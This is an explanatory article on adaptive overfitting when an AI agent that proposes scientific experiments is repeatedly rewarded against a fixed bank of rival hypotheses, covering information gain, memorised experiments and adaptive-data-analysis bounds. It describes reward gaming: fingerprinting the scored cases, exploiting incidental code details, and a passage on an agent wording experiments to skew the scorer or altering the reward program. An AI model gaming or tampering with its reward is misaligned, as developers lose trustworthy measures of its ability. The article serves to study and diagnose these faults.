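# Adaptive overfitting when a discovery agent is repeatedly rewarded against the same hypothesis bank

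## How does an agent earn reward by telling rival hypotheses apart?

Adaptive overfitting to a hypothesis bank can arise when developers train an AI agent to propose scientific experiments. They need a way to score its proposals, and they can do this with a hypothesis bank, which is a fixed set of rival hypotheses usually taken from the scientific literature. The agent earns reward when the outcome of its experiment distinguishes between the rivals. A training run may reward the agent thousands of times against the same set, and the agent may then become very good at separating those hypotheses without getting better at designing experiments on anything else.

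The hypotheses in the bank are called *rivals*, and each must be precise enough to predict an experiment's outcome. For example, "Stress impairs memory" is too vague unless it specifies how much stress, which memory test and how large a drop. The agent earns a *discrimination reward* for an experiment whose outcome separates the rivals.

### From multiple hypotheses to a crucial experiment

The idea of judging an experiment by the explanations it separates comes from human science. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin described how an investigator with a single theory grows fond of it and, without noticing, collects the facts that fit and neglects those that do not. Chamberlin called this parental affection. His remedy was to consider every reasonable explanation at once, so that the investigator does not become attached to any one of them.

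Chamberlin's example was the origin of the Great Lakes basins. Some geologists credited old river valleys, others glaciers, and others a sagging of the earth's crust. Chamberlin thought all three had contributed and that the task was to measure each one's share. This example doesn't fit the mathematics below, which assumes that exactly one rival hypothesis is true. To include it in a hypothesis bank, a designer would have to add mixtures of the three causes as separate hypotheses.

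*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) turned the attitude into a procedure. The scientist devises alternative hypotheses, designs a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, and repeats the process with finer hypotheses about whatever survived. In one of Platt's examples, Watson and Crick's proposal that DNA has two strands left open whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Meselson and Stahl showed with an isotope-labelling experiment that they separate. Platt compared the process to climbing a tree, where each experiment's result determines which branch to take at a fork.

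In Platt's procedure, scientists propose rival hypotheses, design an experiment to tell them apart, and write new hypotheses after every result. An agent with a fixed bank practices only designing the experiment, because its hypotheses are already written and never change.

### The loop

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, built such a loop for a language model, with the guessing game Twenty Questions standing in for the laboratory. A question is the experiment, the answer is the outcome, and the objects that might be the secret one are the rivals. One turn of training runs like this:

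1. The agent reads the questions and answers so far, reasons in text, and proposes the next question.
2. A separate, larger language model estimates how probable each answer would be under each rival. These are probabilities because some questions ("Is it cute?") have no certain answer even for someone who knows the object.
3. A program computes from those estimates how far the answer should narrow the field. That number is the reward.
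4. The answer arrives, the program shifts weight towards the rivals that predicted it, and the next turn starts from the new weights.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that questions which earned more than their alternatives become more likely.

The set of rivals stays the same throughout training, and every game starts with equal weight on each rival. The rivals are everyday objects rather than hypotheses from a literature, but the method would be the same for either.

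### Expected information gain

The usual way to compute the number in step 3 is *expected information gain*, the average fall in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true that an experiment should bring. Lindley proposed it as a criterion for choosing experiments in 1956, according to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024). Over a finite bank it reads:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(p) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(p \mid y)\big]$$

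Here *x* is the experiment and *p* is the list of probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ that the *m* rivals hold before it. *H* is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The formula is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The outcome is *y*, and *p* | *y* is the list of probabilities after it. Bayes' rule gives this list by multiplying each *p*ᵢ by the probability of *y* under rival *i* and rescaling the results to sum to one. The symbol 𝔼 with subscript *y* means the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability under the bank as a whole.

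If a field of plants is dying from one of four equally likely causes (a fungus, a virus, salty soil or a lack of iron), the entropy is 2 bits. Moving some plants to good soil should save them only if the cause is salty soil or a lack of iron. Either outcome leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the experiment gains 1 bit. A fungicide helps only if the cause is the fungus. There is a one-in-four chance that the plants recover, which identifies the cause. Otherwise, three candidates remain, with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the average gain is 0.81 bits. Extra water gains nothing because it should have no effect under any of the four hypotheses.

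Noise lowers these figures. If the plants behave as the true hypothesis predicts only 90% of the time, moving them to good soil yields 0.53 bits instead of 1.

In a simulation, where the designer knows which rival hypothesis is true, the agent can also be rewarded for the actual outcome. To calculate this realised reward, the designer divides the probability that the true hypothesis assigned to the outcome by the probability that the bank as a whole assigned to it, then takes the logarithm. In the noisy soil experiment, the reward is 0.85 bits when the plants behave as predicted and minus 2.32 bits when they do not, so its expected value is the same 0.53 bits. Kriz and colleagues use the expected value directly as the reward, which removes the luck of the single draw.

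The reward has a ceiling. Entropy is at its highest when every hypothesis has the same probability, as Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, note in setting out the approach. Put 1/*m* for every *p*ᵢ and the sum becomes:

$$H(p) = -m \cdot \frac{1}{m}\log_2\frac{1}{m} = \log_2 m$$

The average entropy left after an experiment cannot be negative, so the gain cannot exceed log₂ *m*. The gain reaches this maximum only if every possible outcome rules out all but one rival. For equally likely rivals, the maximum is 4 bits in a bank of 16 and just under 10 bits in a bank of 1,000.

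Running more experiments does not raise the limit. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the expected gains of successive steps add up to the expected gain of the whole sequence. That total is still at most log₂ *m* bits, because the sequence starts with the same log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty. The possible outcomes also limit the gain from each experiment, so a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, however many rivals there are.

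An agent that has earned its 4 bits has found out which of the bank's 16 hypotheses fits best, and the formula assumes that the truth is among them. Kriz and colleagues state that their reward is exact over the listed set, but not necessarily over everything that might be true.

### The older rule: go where the predictions differ most

Statisticians had a simpler rule before the entropy criterion reached this problem. Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965 that, with two competing models, the next observation should go to the point where their predictions lie furthest apart. In the form that *Robust Discrimination Designs* gives, the experimenter fits both models to the data so far and picks the *x* that maximises the squared difference:

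$$\{\eta_1(x) - \eta_0(x)\}^2$$

The two η terms are the fitted predictions. For more than two models, later authors summed the differences over all pairs.

Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018) write in *GPdoemd*, a paper on software for designing such experiments, that the rule is still popular because it is simple. However, it ignores how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose two models of a chemical reaction disagree by 10 points of yield at 80 degrees, where each prediction could be off by 20, and by 4 points at 40 degrees, where each could be off by 1. The rule selects 80 degrees because the disagreement is larger there, but the result will probably not show which model is better. Box and Hill raised this objection in 1967 and proposed using the fall in entropy instead. The integral was hard to compute, so they maximised an upper bound on it. Meeter and colleagues found this strange,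 since a lower bound would at least guarantee a minimum fall.

Entropy-based criteria can also miss distinctions between hypotheses. Olofsson and colleagues report a criticism by Michalik and others that Box and Hill's entropy-based criterion favours experiments that split the models into groups. The soil experiment above does this, separating infection from soil trouble but not fungus from virus. Whether this is a defect depends on what the experimenter needs to know.

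### Settling a question and training an agent

A bank can serve two quite different purposes, and the difference decides whether overfitting is a worry at all.

In the statistical tradition, a bank lists the real candidate answers to one question, and experiments are used to choose among them. *A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty* (Ai, Dette and colleagues, 2023) starts with a researcher who has a list of candidate models and wants experiments that will identify the true one and estimate its parameters well. Meeter and colleagues compared procedures on a toy version of the problem, finding the one coin in a set that lands heads at a different rate from the rest. In 700 simulated runs of one variant, every procedure ended on the right coin. Finding that coin is all that counts as success, whether or not the procedure has learned something that carries over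 to other coins, so it is appropriate for an experimenter to tailor every experiment to the listed candidates.

This can go wrong if the true model isn't on the list. Box and Hill's method ranks the models against each other, so one always comes out on top, even if all are bad. Olofsson and colleagues report that other statisticians test each model against the data separately, which allows them to reject every model.

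When training an agent, by contrast, the developer already knows, or can simulate, which rival is true in each practice case. The developer wants an agent that designs good experiments on questions outside the bank, rather than answers to the practice cases. Success therefore depends on how the agent performs on *fresh rivals*, which are hypotheses from the same intended population that have had no influence on its reward. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, who also train a language model on Twenty Questions, write in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) that it remains open whether such training improves information gathering in general or only fits the model to the task. Both they and Kriz's group therefore tested their models on categories of object that were absent from training, and on medical dialogues.

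### Why the bank is fixed

Instead of reusing the same rival hypotheses, an agent could write fresh ones. But if it also earns reward for separating them, it can earn more by choosing hypotheses that are easy to separate. For example, a whale is easier to tell from a teaspoon than a blue whale is from a fin whale. The equivalent in science is testing a favoured theory against a straw man.

Hartmann and colleagues draw the candidate answers from the model under training, and the same model estimates the answer to the question under each candidate. The agent therefore influences both the candidates and the predictions used to score it. A filter limits this influence by removing candidates that contradict earlier answers, and so does a second reward for naming the secret object, which a separate, frozen model judges. Kriz and colleagues give the agent no control over the rival hypotheses or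 their predictions. The reason they give is more about quality than cheating, since an outside list can include hypotheses the agent would be unlikely to think of, and a separate model can estimate the answers more reliably. A fixed list also takes less computation because the program can store the estimates and reuse them.

*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) makes a serious case against fixing the list, arguing that models specified in advance may all be wrong and that they limit discovery. Its system, built to infer how a simulated learner makes its choices, creates new rivals in every cycle. It trains a batch of small neural networks on the data so far, then finds and runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most. It needed five to ten times fewer experiments than random experimentation did. This is close to Platt's full procedure, and the weak-rival problem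 hardly arises, because a network is unlikely to enter the batch unless it can predict data it was not fitted to. The experiment search also starts from scratch in each cycle, so no agent collects reward over thousands of rounds. Without those two protections, the case for an outside list would apply again.

### What benchmarks have to do with it

Machine learning has long reused fixed sets of cases, and its terms apply here. Developers usually divide their examples into three parts. They train the model on the *training set*, compare versions and settings on the *validation set*, and keep the *test set* back to measure the finished model. The test score is a fair estimate of performance on new cases only because the test cases had no influence on the model.

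A test set becomes a less fair measure with repeated use. Suppose a thousand programs guess at random on a test set of 100 yes-or-no cases. The best will get about 66 right by luck, and on 100 new cases it will fall back to about 50. A developer who repeatedly tries a change and keeps it if the test score rises is making the same kind of selection one step at a time. The result is *adaptive overfitting*, a rise in score on a reused evaluation set that comes from earlier feedback on that set and does not carry over to new cases. *Adaptive data analysis* is the branch of statistics that covers what stays valid when each question to a dataset depends on earlier answers, and it gives limits on how often anyone can safely query the data.

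For a bank the correspondence runs as follows.

| On a benchmark | With a hypothesis bank |
|---|---|
| the model | the agent's experimental policy, meaning how it chooses an experiment given what it has seen |
| a test example | a rival |
| accuracy on the test set | discrimination reward against the bank |
| a look at the test score | a *reward release*, one occasion on which the agent or its training process receives information computed from the bank |
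| new examples from the same source | fresh rivals |
| the loss of accuracy on new examples | the *transfer gap*, the agent's score against the bank minus its score against fresh rivals |

Strictly speaking, a hypothesis bank used to compute reward is a training set, and a model is expected to do better on its training set than elsewhere. This becomes a problem when the developer also treats rising reward as evidence that the agent designs better experiments. The same rival hypotheses then serve as a test set too, after being used for far more scores than one team usually gets from a benchmark. A run with 1,000 updates and 16 scored proposals per update releases 16,000 scores.

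The analogy is loose in places. A benchmark scores each example separately, but the discrimination reward depends on how the rivals differ from one another, so adding or removing one rival can change the value of every experiment. Rivals from a literature are hypotheses that somebody found worth publishing, often in answer to each other. They aren't a random sample, and it isn't obvious what population a fresh rival should come from. The transfer gap is also affected by the maximum reward, which depends on the number of rivals. A perfect agent would earn 4 bits against a bank of 16 and 3 bits against 8 fresh rivals, giving a gap of one bit without any overfitting. The gap is only meaningful if the two sets are the same size and about equally hard to separate.

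## How can a high score against the bank stop meaning good experiments?

An agent can earn a high discrimination reward by working out what each rival hypothesis predicts and looking for an experiment for which the predictions differ, or by remembering which experiments scored well last time. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two. A high score can stop reflecting experimental skill in three ways. The agent may memorise experiments that separate these rivals, exploit incidental details of their wording or code, or stop exploring experiments for which all the rivals predict the same result.

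### Memorising experiments

For example, a bank might contain eight equally likely rival hypotheses that can be tested with three noiseless yes-or-no experiments, A, B and C. The three answers can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, and each hypothesis in this bank predicts a different one.

| Rival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |
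| 5 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes |

Experiment A leaves four of the bank's eight rival hypotheses, B leaves two and C leaves one. Each halving is worth 1 bit, so the agent earns 3 bits, the maximum for this bank.

An agent can collect the full 3 bits in every episode by proposing A, B and C without reading the task. Training can produce this habit gradually. Early on, the agent tries many experiments, most of which split the bank less evenly than these three. The algorithm makes A, B and C more likely each time they come up, until the agent proposes little else. It then has no incentive to change, because reasoning its way to the same three experiments would earn the same reward. With several banks in rotation, the agent must also recognise from the task's wording which bank it faces. Behaviour that depends on recognising the particular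 cases used for scoring is called *fingerprinting*.

Now suppose the truth is a ninth hypothesis. The eight rivals use all eight patterns, so the ninth must share its pattern with one of them, say rival 6. The agent runs A, B and C, gets yes, no and yes, and concludes with complete certainty that rival 6 is true. It will make this mistake every time the ninth hypothesis is true. More generally, when every available model is false, Bayesian updating settles on the models that come closest to the data, and these may not be close to the truth in the respects a scientist cares about (*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, 2010).

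A fourth experiment might tell the ninth hypothesis from rival 6, but the agent would get no reward for running it because its uncertainty over the bank is already zero. Hartmann and colleagues point out that expected information gain gives feedback on each question but not on whether the search succeeds, which is one reason they add a reward for naming the right object. That second reward wouldn't help here, because the agent's final answers are all correct as long as the truth in training always comes from the bank.

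Fresh rivals would expose the habit, but the drop in score would be smaller than one might expect. Suppose eight fresh rivals each predict one of the eight patterns at random. Some patterns will match two or three rivals and others none, so A, B and C will earn about 2.25 bits on average, which leaves a transfer gap of 0.75 bits. Any three experiments with equally random outcomes would earn as much, so the agent gets three-quarters of the maximum score with no skill.

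Real banks are larger and real experiments are noisier, and memorising isn't inevitable. After training on one list of 200 animals, Kriz and colleagues' reasoning model solved more games than the untrained model, including games about plants, celebrities and countries. A version trained to produce the question directly, without reasoning first, did better than the untrained model on celebrities and countries but worse on plants. Perhaps reasoning afresh each time protects against stock questions, but the comparison didn't test memorising, and the rival hypotheses were everyday objects.

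### Exploiting details of the wording or code

A theory on its own rarely predicts a number. Somebody has to add parameter values, a noise level and rules for odd cases, and the reward formula uses only the resulting predictions. An experiment therefore gets the same reward whether it separates two rival theories because of what they claim or because of an added detail.

Suppose two theories differ on how fertiliser speeds up growth in warm weather. The programmer of one set growth to exactly zero below 5 degrees, to stop the simulation from producing negative heights. The programmer of the other let growth tail off smoothly. An experiment at 4 degrees may distinguish the two programs perfectly without providing any evidence about fertiliser. The agent starts training with no information about the cut-off. It has to try a cold experiment by chance and receive a higher reward than usual, so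 a long training run gives it more opportunities to find such details.

An agent may also overfit to legitimate details of the bank, such as its parameter values and wording. To design an experiment that separates two regression models, a statistician usually has to assume values for their parameters, and *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) shows that the best design depends sensitively on those values. That result concerns one-off designs, not agents in training. But a bank keeps the same values throughout training, so the agent may learn to choose experiments that suit those particular values. If a language model estimates the predictions, as in Kriz and colleagues' loop, wording can have a similar effect. A hypothesis worded with "always" may get a more extreme probability than one worded with "tends to", even if their authors meant the same thing.

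### A design that exposes a tie-breaking rule

It can be hard to tell whether a design exploits a detail or tests a theory. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023) give a good example in *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*. They studied how people play a bandit task, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between options with fixed but unknown payout probabilities. Each block had three options and 30 choices.

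There were three candidate models of the players' behaviour. The "win-stay" model repeats a choice that was just rewarded and otherwise explores, favouring options that might be the best. The "sticky" model usually takes the option with the best record so far, but a stickiness setting makes it more or less likely to repeat its last choice. The "hidden-state" model moves between an exploring state and an exploiting state.

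Experimenters normally give the options middling payout probabilities. Valentin and colleagues instead searched for the pair of blocks with the highest expected information gain about which model was right. The search returned payout probabilities of roughly 0, 0 and 0.6 for one block and 1, 1 and 0 for the other. When two options pay every time, a player who only wants payouts has no reason to prefer either, so staying with one or switching between them shows directly how sticky the player is. With middling probabilities, a switch could also be a reaction to a loss.

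In simulations, these extreme designs identified the right model considerably more often than conventional ones. Valentin and colleagues then recruited 326 people and gave each of them either the extreme designs or conventional ones. The extreme designs left less uncertainty about which model fitted each person, but they also changed the answer:

| Best-fitting model | Extreme designs | Conventional designs |
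|---|---|---|
| Win-stay | 37% | 36% |
| Sticky | 45% | 14% |
| Hidden-state | 18% | 51% |

The design is good science because stickiness is a claim about people. The sticky model includes the setting because people may tend to repeat their choices, and the experiment shows whether they do. If the same design had separated the models only because one program picks the first option on its list when two are tied, it would have earned the same reward but tested only a programming shortcut. A designer can check for this by rewriting the rival model in another form that its supporters would accept as the same theory, then recalculating the gain. The gain should remain only if it comes from stickiness rather than list order.

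Even a fair test of a theory may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Valentin and colleagues suggest that some people may change strategy with the environment, sticking to their choices when payouts are reliable, and none of the three models allows for that. They also leave open whether payouts that are certain resemble the situations people face outside the laboratory. Their remedies include limiting the number of options with such payouts and running several different kinds of high-scoring design. They could consider these problems because a person looked at the winning design and asked what it was exposing, which nobody does for every proposal in a training run with thousands of them.

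### Neglecting what the rivals agree on

In the example of the dying plants, all four hypotheses predicted that extra water wouldn't help. Suppose somebody waters the plants anyway, and they recover in field after field. That result would count against all four hypotheses and teach the experimenter more than any comparison between them could. The agent would still earn no reward for proposing the experiment.

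The reason is in Bayes' rule. If every rival gives an outcome the same probability *q*, the update multiplies every rival's probability by *q*, and the rescaling cancels it:

$$\frac{p_i\,q}{\sum_j p_j\,q} = p_i$$

With the 10% error rate used earlier, each hypothesis assigns recovery a probability of 0.1. The probability of each hypothesis starts at 0.25, falls to 0.025 after the multiplication and returns to 0.25 after the rescaling, however many fields recover. The agent therefore earns no reward if it proposes watering during early training, and the algorithm makes it more likely to propose soil and fungicide experiments instead. By the end of training, it may never propose watering, even for a new set of rivals that includes drought.

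Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, prove a simple case of this. A scientist's model has one unknown number, θ, and two experiments are available. According to the model, experiment *e*₁ returns θ plus noise and *e*₂ returns zero plus noise, but *e*₂ actually returns a nonzero value plus noise. A policy that always picks the experiment expected to reveal the most about θ will pick *e*₁ every time, so the scientist never discovers that the model is wrong about *e*₂.

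Their simulations suggest that the harm can be large. On 400 simulated systems, a method that chose experiments where its candidate models disagreed recovered the right mechanism 57.75% of the time. A method that could also propose changes to the models, and experiments to test those changes, reached 89.5%, though it differed in other ways too. Spreading the experiments evenly over the available range did worse than either, at 47%. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) reports similar neglect in language-model agents, which entered the region of a hidden peak less often than random search would have, although those agents came up with the rival equations themselves.

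### Faults that don't come from reuse

Cang's agents neglected important experiments even though they had no reused bank to overfit, so adaptive overfitting is not the only possible cause. Three other faults can also produce high scores alongside poor experiments, and each needs a different remedy.

A bank may be weak from the start. Kriz and colleagues trained one copy of their model on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals, then tested both in games where they had to identify animals of any kind. "Is it a mammal?" is a strong question about animals in general, but it gets almost no reward in training when every candidate is a mammal. The copy trained on mammals solved 16.7% of the games, while the other copy solved 41.3%. The mammal-trained copy did worse than the untrained model on animals that weren't mammals, and worse than the other copy even on mammals. They suggest that a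 broader set exposes the model to features that are also useful within the narrower group.

A bank may also omit the true hypothesis, as the bank of eight did when the ninth was true. Rainforth and colleagues explain that Bayesian methods represent uncertainty within a model but not uncertainty about whether the model is correct, so a design procedure can get stuck on near-identical experiments. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) measured the effect of wrong models on simulated regression problems. When the assumed family of curves included the true one, adaptive designs led efficiently to a model that predicted well across the whole range. When the family was too simple, adaptive designs produced worse predictions than random measurements did. No agent in these simulations collected reward over thousands of rounds, so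 the worse predictions came from the assumed models.

Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, asked whether failures of this kind are overfitting. They ran about 9,000 simulations of scientific communities in which each scientist's theory was a small neural network. Scientists who experimented where theories disagreed explained their own data better than those who experimented at random, but they understood the simulated world less well. Across groups, a closer fit to their own data tended to go with a better understanding of the world (a rank correlation of 0.35), which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce. The scientists who sought disagreement understood the world less well because this strategy had led them to collect data from a narrow part of it that was easy to explain.

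How far this holds is unsettled. *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on four models of human cognition. Random experiments usually did better than model-driven ones, but for choices between gambles, seeking experiments likely to refute the current model worked best. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova also thinks it is too early to give up carefully designed experiments.

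The remaining possibility is that the agent tampers with the scorer. If a language model estimates what each rival predicts, the agent could word an experiment so that the estimates come out extreme, whatever the experiment involves. An agent with access to the files could alter the program that calculates the reward. In both cases the recorded score is false, whereas in adaptive overfitting it is accurate because the experiments do separate the rivals in the bank.

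A developer can tell these faults apart by checking whether the fault grows as the bank is reused. But training can do harm even without reuse. The copy trained on mammals ended up worse than the untrained model on other animals, and giving it new mammals at every update would probably have done the same harm. The comparison therefore needs two agents with the same amount of training, one rewarded against the same bank throughout and the other against new rivals from the same source at every update.

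| Fault | Same bank throughout | New rivals at every update |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | The transfer gap widens as rewards accumulate | The gap stays small |
| Weak bank | The agent lacks distinctions that the source lacks | It lacks the same distinctions |
| Missing truth | The agent mistakes the truth for a listed rival | It does the same if the whole source omits the truth |
| Tampering | The recorded score is higher than an independent recalculation | The recorded score is still too high |

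The agent may neglect watering because the rivals in one bank happen to agree about it, while other published hypotheses do not. The neglect would then come from reuse, since the agent would sometimes earn reward for proposing watering if it were scored against new rivals. If nobody in the field has thought of drought, new rivals from the same literature won't help, so the neglect doesn't come from reuse.

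### When memorising is the right thing to do

One could object that an agent that has memorized which three experiments separate the eight competing hypotheses is an expert doing its job. Scientists want to know which of the theories in their field is right, and they may not care about new ones that nobody defends. Valentin and colleagues put the choice between a set of models at the core of many scientific questions. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, warns that the space of possible experiments is vast, and that scientists who measure first and look for hypotheses later end up wandering through it at random.

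That's correct for settling a question, but a laboratory needs to find the three experiments only once. After it has written "A, B, C" on a card, the agent has nothing more to learn about separating those eight theories. Rewarding the agent thousands more times makes sense only if the developer wants a skill that works on other questions, where the card doesn't help.

The objection also applies only to memorising. Even a laboratory with a single question to settle gains nothing from a cold experiment that separates two programs by an arbitrary cut-off. It would also want to know that watering had saved the plants.

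Expertise in one field is harder to classify. New theories about how people choose between options will probably resemble the old ones, so an agent that has learned to create ties may do well on them but fail completely on theories of memory. Whether that counts as overfitting depends on which new theories the developer intended the agent to handle, and the developer has to decide that before seeing the scores.

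## How many reward releases can a bank give before its score is unreliable?

The number of reward releases a bank can give before its score is unreliable depends on how many rival hypotheses it holds and how much each release reveals. The known limits come from adaptive data analysis, which covers test sets in general rather than hypothesis banks. They assume the score is an average over independently sampled cases.

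### Picking the best of many

A toy bank that meets this assumption holds 50 rivals to a standard theory. For each rival, exactly one of two experiments, A or B, separates it from the standard theory, and the rival's description gives no clue which. A policy is a rule for choosing A or B from the description. In the long run, every policy chooses the separating experiment for half of such rivals, so no policy is better than any other.

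Against a fixed set of 50 rivals, a policy's score will differ from 0.5 by luck, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071. If a developer scores 1,000 independent policies, the best should score about 0.73, or 3.24 standard errors above the average. Against fresh rivals it will score 0.5, a transfer gap of 0.23, even though no policy has received any feedback.

This kind of inflation grows slowly with the number of policies. The best of a million policies would score about 0.83 on the same bank. With 500 rivals instead of 50, the best of 1,000 would score only about 0.57. The number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, as long as the developer fixes every policy before seeing any scores.

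### When feedback shapes the next attempt

Now suppose the developer reports one bit about each of the 1,000 policies: whether it separated more than half of the 50 rivals. About 440 did. An agent can combine these 440 into a new policy that decides by majority vote which experiment to run for each rival.

Each of the 440 policies is right about roughly 56% of the rivals in the bank, because the agent kept only policies that happened to do well there. A majority vote of all 440 is almost always right, so the new policy scores about 0.99 on the bank. On fresh rivals each of the 440 is right only half the time, and the new policy scores 0.5. The gap between the bank score and the fresh score is therefore almost 0.5, compared with 0.23 when the agent picked the single best policy.

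Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, ran a version of this "boosting attack" on a simulated machine learning competition with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attack works without knowing which 4,000 those are, so keeping the contents of a bank secret would not prevent it. (The Ladder of the title is a leaderboard that limits the damage by publishing a score only when it clearly beats the previous best.)

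A typical reinforcement learning algorithm does something similar to this attack, even though nobody intends it to. It moves the policy towards attempts that scored above average, and thousands of these small moves add up much like votes.

### Counting the bits

There is a simple way to limit the damage from any strategy, including ones nobody has thought of. It starts with a single policy that the developer fixes before drawing the bank. If the bank contains *m* independently drawn rivals and each contributes between 0 and 1 to the average, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the bank score differs from the true score by more than ε:

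$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{bank score} - \text{true score}| > \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

Then suppose the agent receives *k* releases of one bit each. There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. Once the agent's random choices are fixed, each sequence leads to exactly one final policy, so one could in principle write down all 2ᵏ final policies before drawing the bank. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each policy on that list. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is at most the sum of the individual chances, and setting this sum equal to a tolerated failure rate δ gives:

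$$2^k \cdot 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2} = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's score is within this ε of its true value. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove more generally that if *k* bits can describe everything an analyst has learned from the data, the chance of a bad outcome rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. They use this result to analyse one of their methods for reusing a test set, while another, Thresholdout, relies on added noise.

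At 95% confidence and an error of ±0.1, the formula requires the following numbers of rivals.

| One-bit releases | Rivals needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 185 |
| 10 | 532 |
| 50 | 1,918 |
| 1,000 | 34,842 |
| 16,000 | 554,703 |

Each extra bit of feedback raises the number of rivals needed by about 35. Testing 1,000 policies fixed in advance takes only 530 rivals in total, about the same as ten bits of feedback, because ten bits can lead to 1,024 different final policies.

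We can also solve the formula for the number of releases a bank can give. With a tolerance of ±0.1, a bank of 500 rivals can give 9 one-bit releases and a bank of 1,000 can give 23. With a tolerance of ±0.2, the limits rise to 52 and 110.

By this formula, a bank of 100 rivals guarantees only ±0.136, not ±0.1, even for a policy that has never received feedback from it. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, however. If each rival is scored as a hit or miss, the normal approximation gives ±0.098, so 100 rivals would be just enough for a single measurement. The approximation makes little difference once there is feedback, since 50 releases would still need about 1,760 rivals, compared with 1,918 under Hoeffding's inequality.

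A reinforcement learning run is far outside this range. Even if the developer cut each reward to a single bit, the run of 16,000 rewards described earlier would require more than half a million rivals, which is surely more than any literature contains. With 64-bit rewards, it would require about 35 million.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) does the same calculation for a search in which a language model repeatedly revises a program and keeps the version that scores best. The bound has the same form but covers every candidate scored during the search, and it limits only how far a score can be too high. With ten rounds and three test cases, the bound is 1.33 times the range of the score even with one bit of feedback per round, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the range would take about 530 cases with one-bit feedback, and about 67,000 with the detailed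 numbers the search actually received.

After 16,000 rewards the guarantee is empty. The agent may well be as good as its score suggests, but the developer can't infer that from the size of the bank.

### What added noise can buy

The bit count treats every bit as revealing as much as possible about the bank, but better methods make each answer reveal less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied an analyst who asks for the population averages of many quantities, choosing each question based on earlier answers. Here *k* is the number of questions, and each answer is a number rather than a single bit. If the analyst always receives the exact sample average, the sample may have to grow in proportion to *k*, which is no better than collecting new data for every question.

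Their remedy is to add random noise to the answers, following *differential privacy*, a standard under which swapping any one case in the data barely changes the probability of any answer. The analyst can then learn about the population but hardly anything about the particular cases in the sample. They proved three main results:

- Independent noise on each answer reduces the required sample to roughly the order of √*k*, and the method is fast enough to use.
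- A more elaborate method needs a sample that grows only with a power of log *k*. However, its running time grows with the number of possible cases, which makes it impractical when each case has many features.
- If the questions come in *r* rounds, and the analyst sees answers only between rounds, a fast method needs a sample of order *r* log *k*.

The number of rounds matters for a bank because it depends on how often the developer updates the agent. A developer who scores 16,000 proposals in ten batches, and keeps the agent fixed during each batch, uses ten rounds. Updating the agent after every 16 proposals would bring the total to 1,000 rounds.

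A sample of order √*k* is close to the best possible in general. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can accurately answer more than about *n*³ such questions from *n* cases. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about *n*², which means that answering *k* questions requires a sample of order √*k*. The analyst in these proofs is an adversary who knows the true population and picks questions to expose which cases are in the sample. When cases are complex enough, even methods with unlimited computing time need a sample of order √*k*.

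A bank needs about 1,300 to 13,000 cases to answer 16,000 adaptively chosen questions to within ±0.1, according to the standard bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is far fewer than half a million, but still a lot for a bank drawn from the literature.

At least one method avoids the √*k* limit. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) gives a fast method whose required sample grows only with log *k*, provided that the population makes up a sizeable part of some larger population that a known program can generate. A developer who writes a program to generate rival hypotheses and then filters out the implausible ones might meet this condition, if the filter keeps a large enough share. A bank of published theories probably doesn't, because no program generates them. Another drawback is that halving the permitted error multiplies the required sample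 by about 16.

### When the agent can recognise the cases

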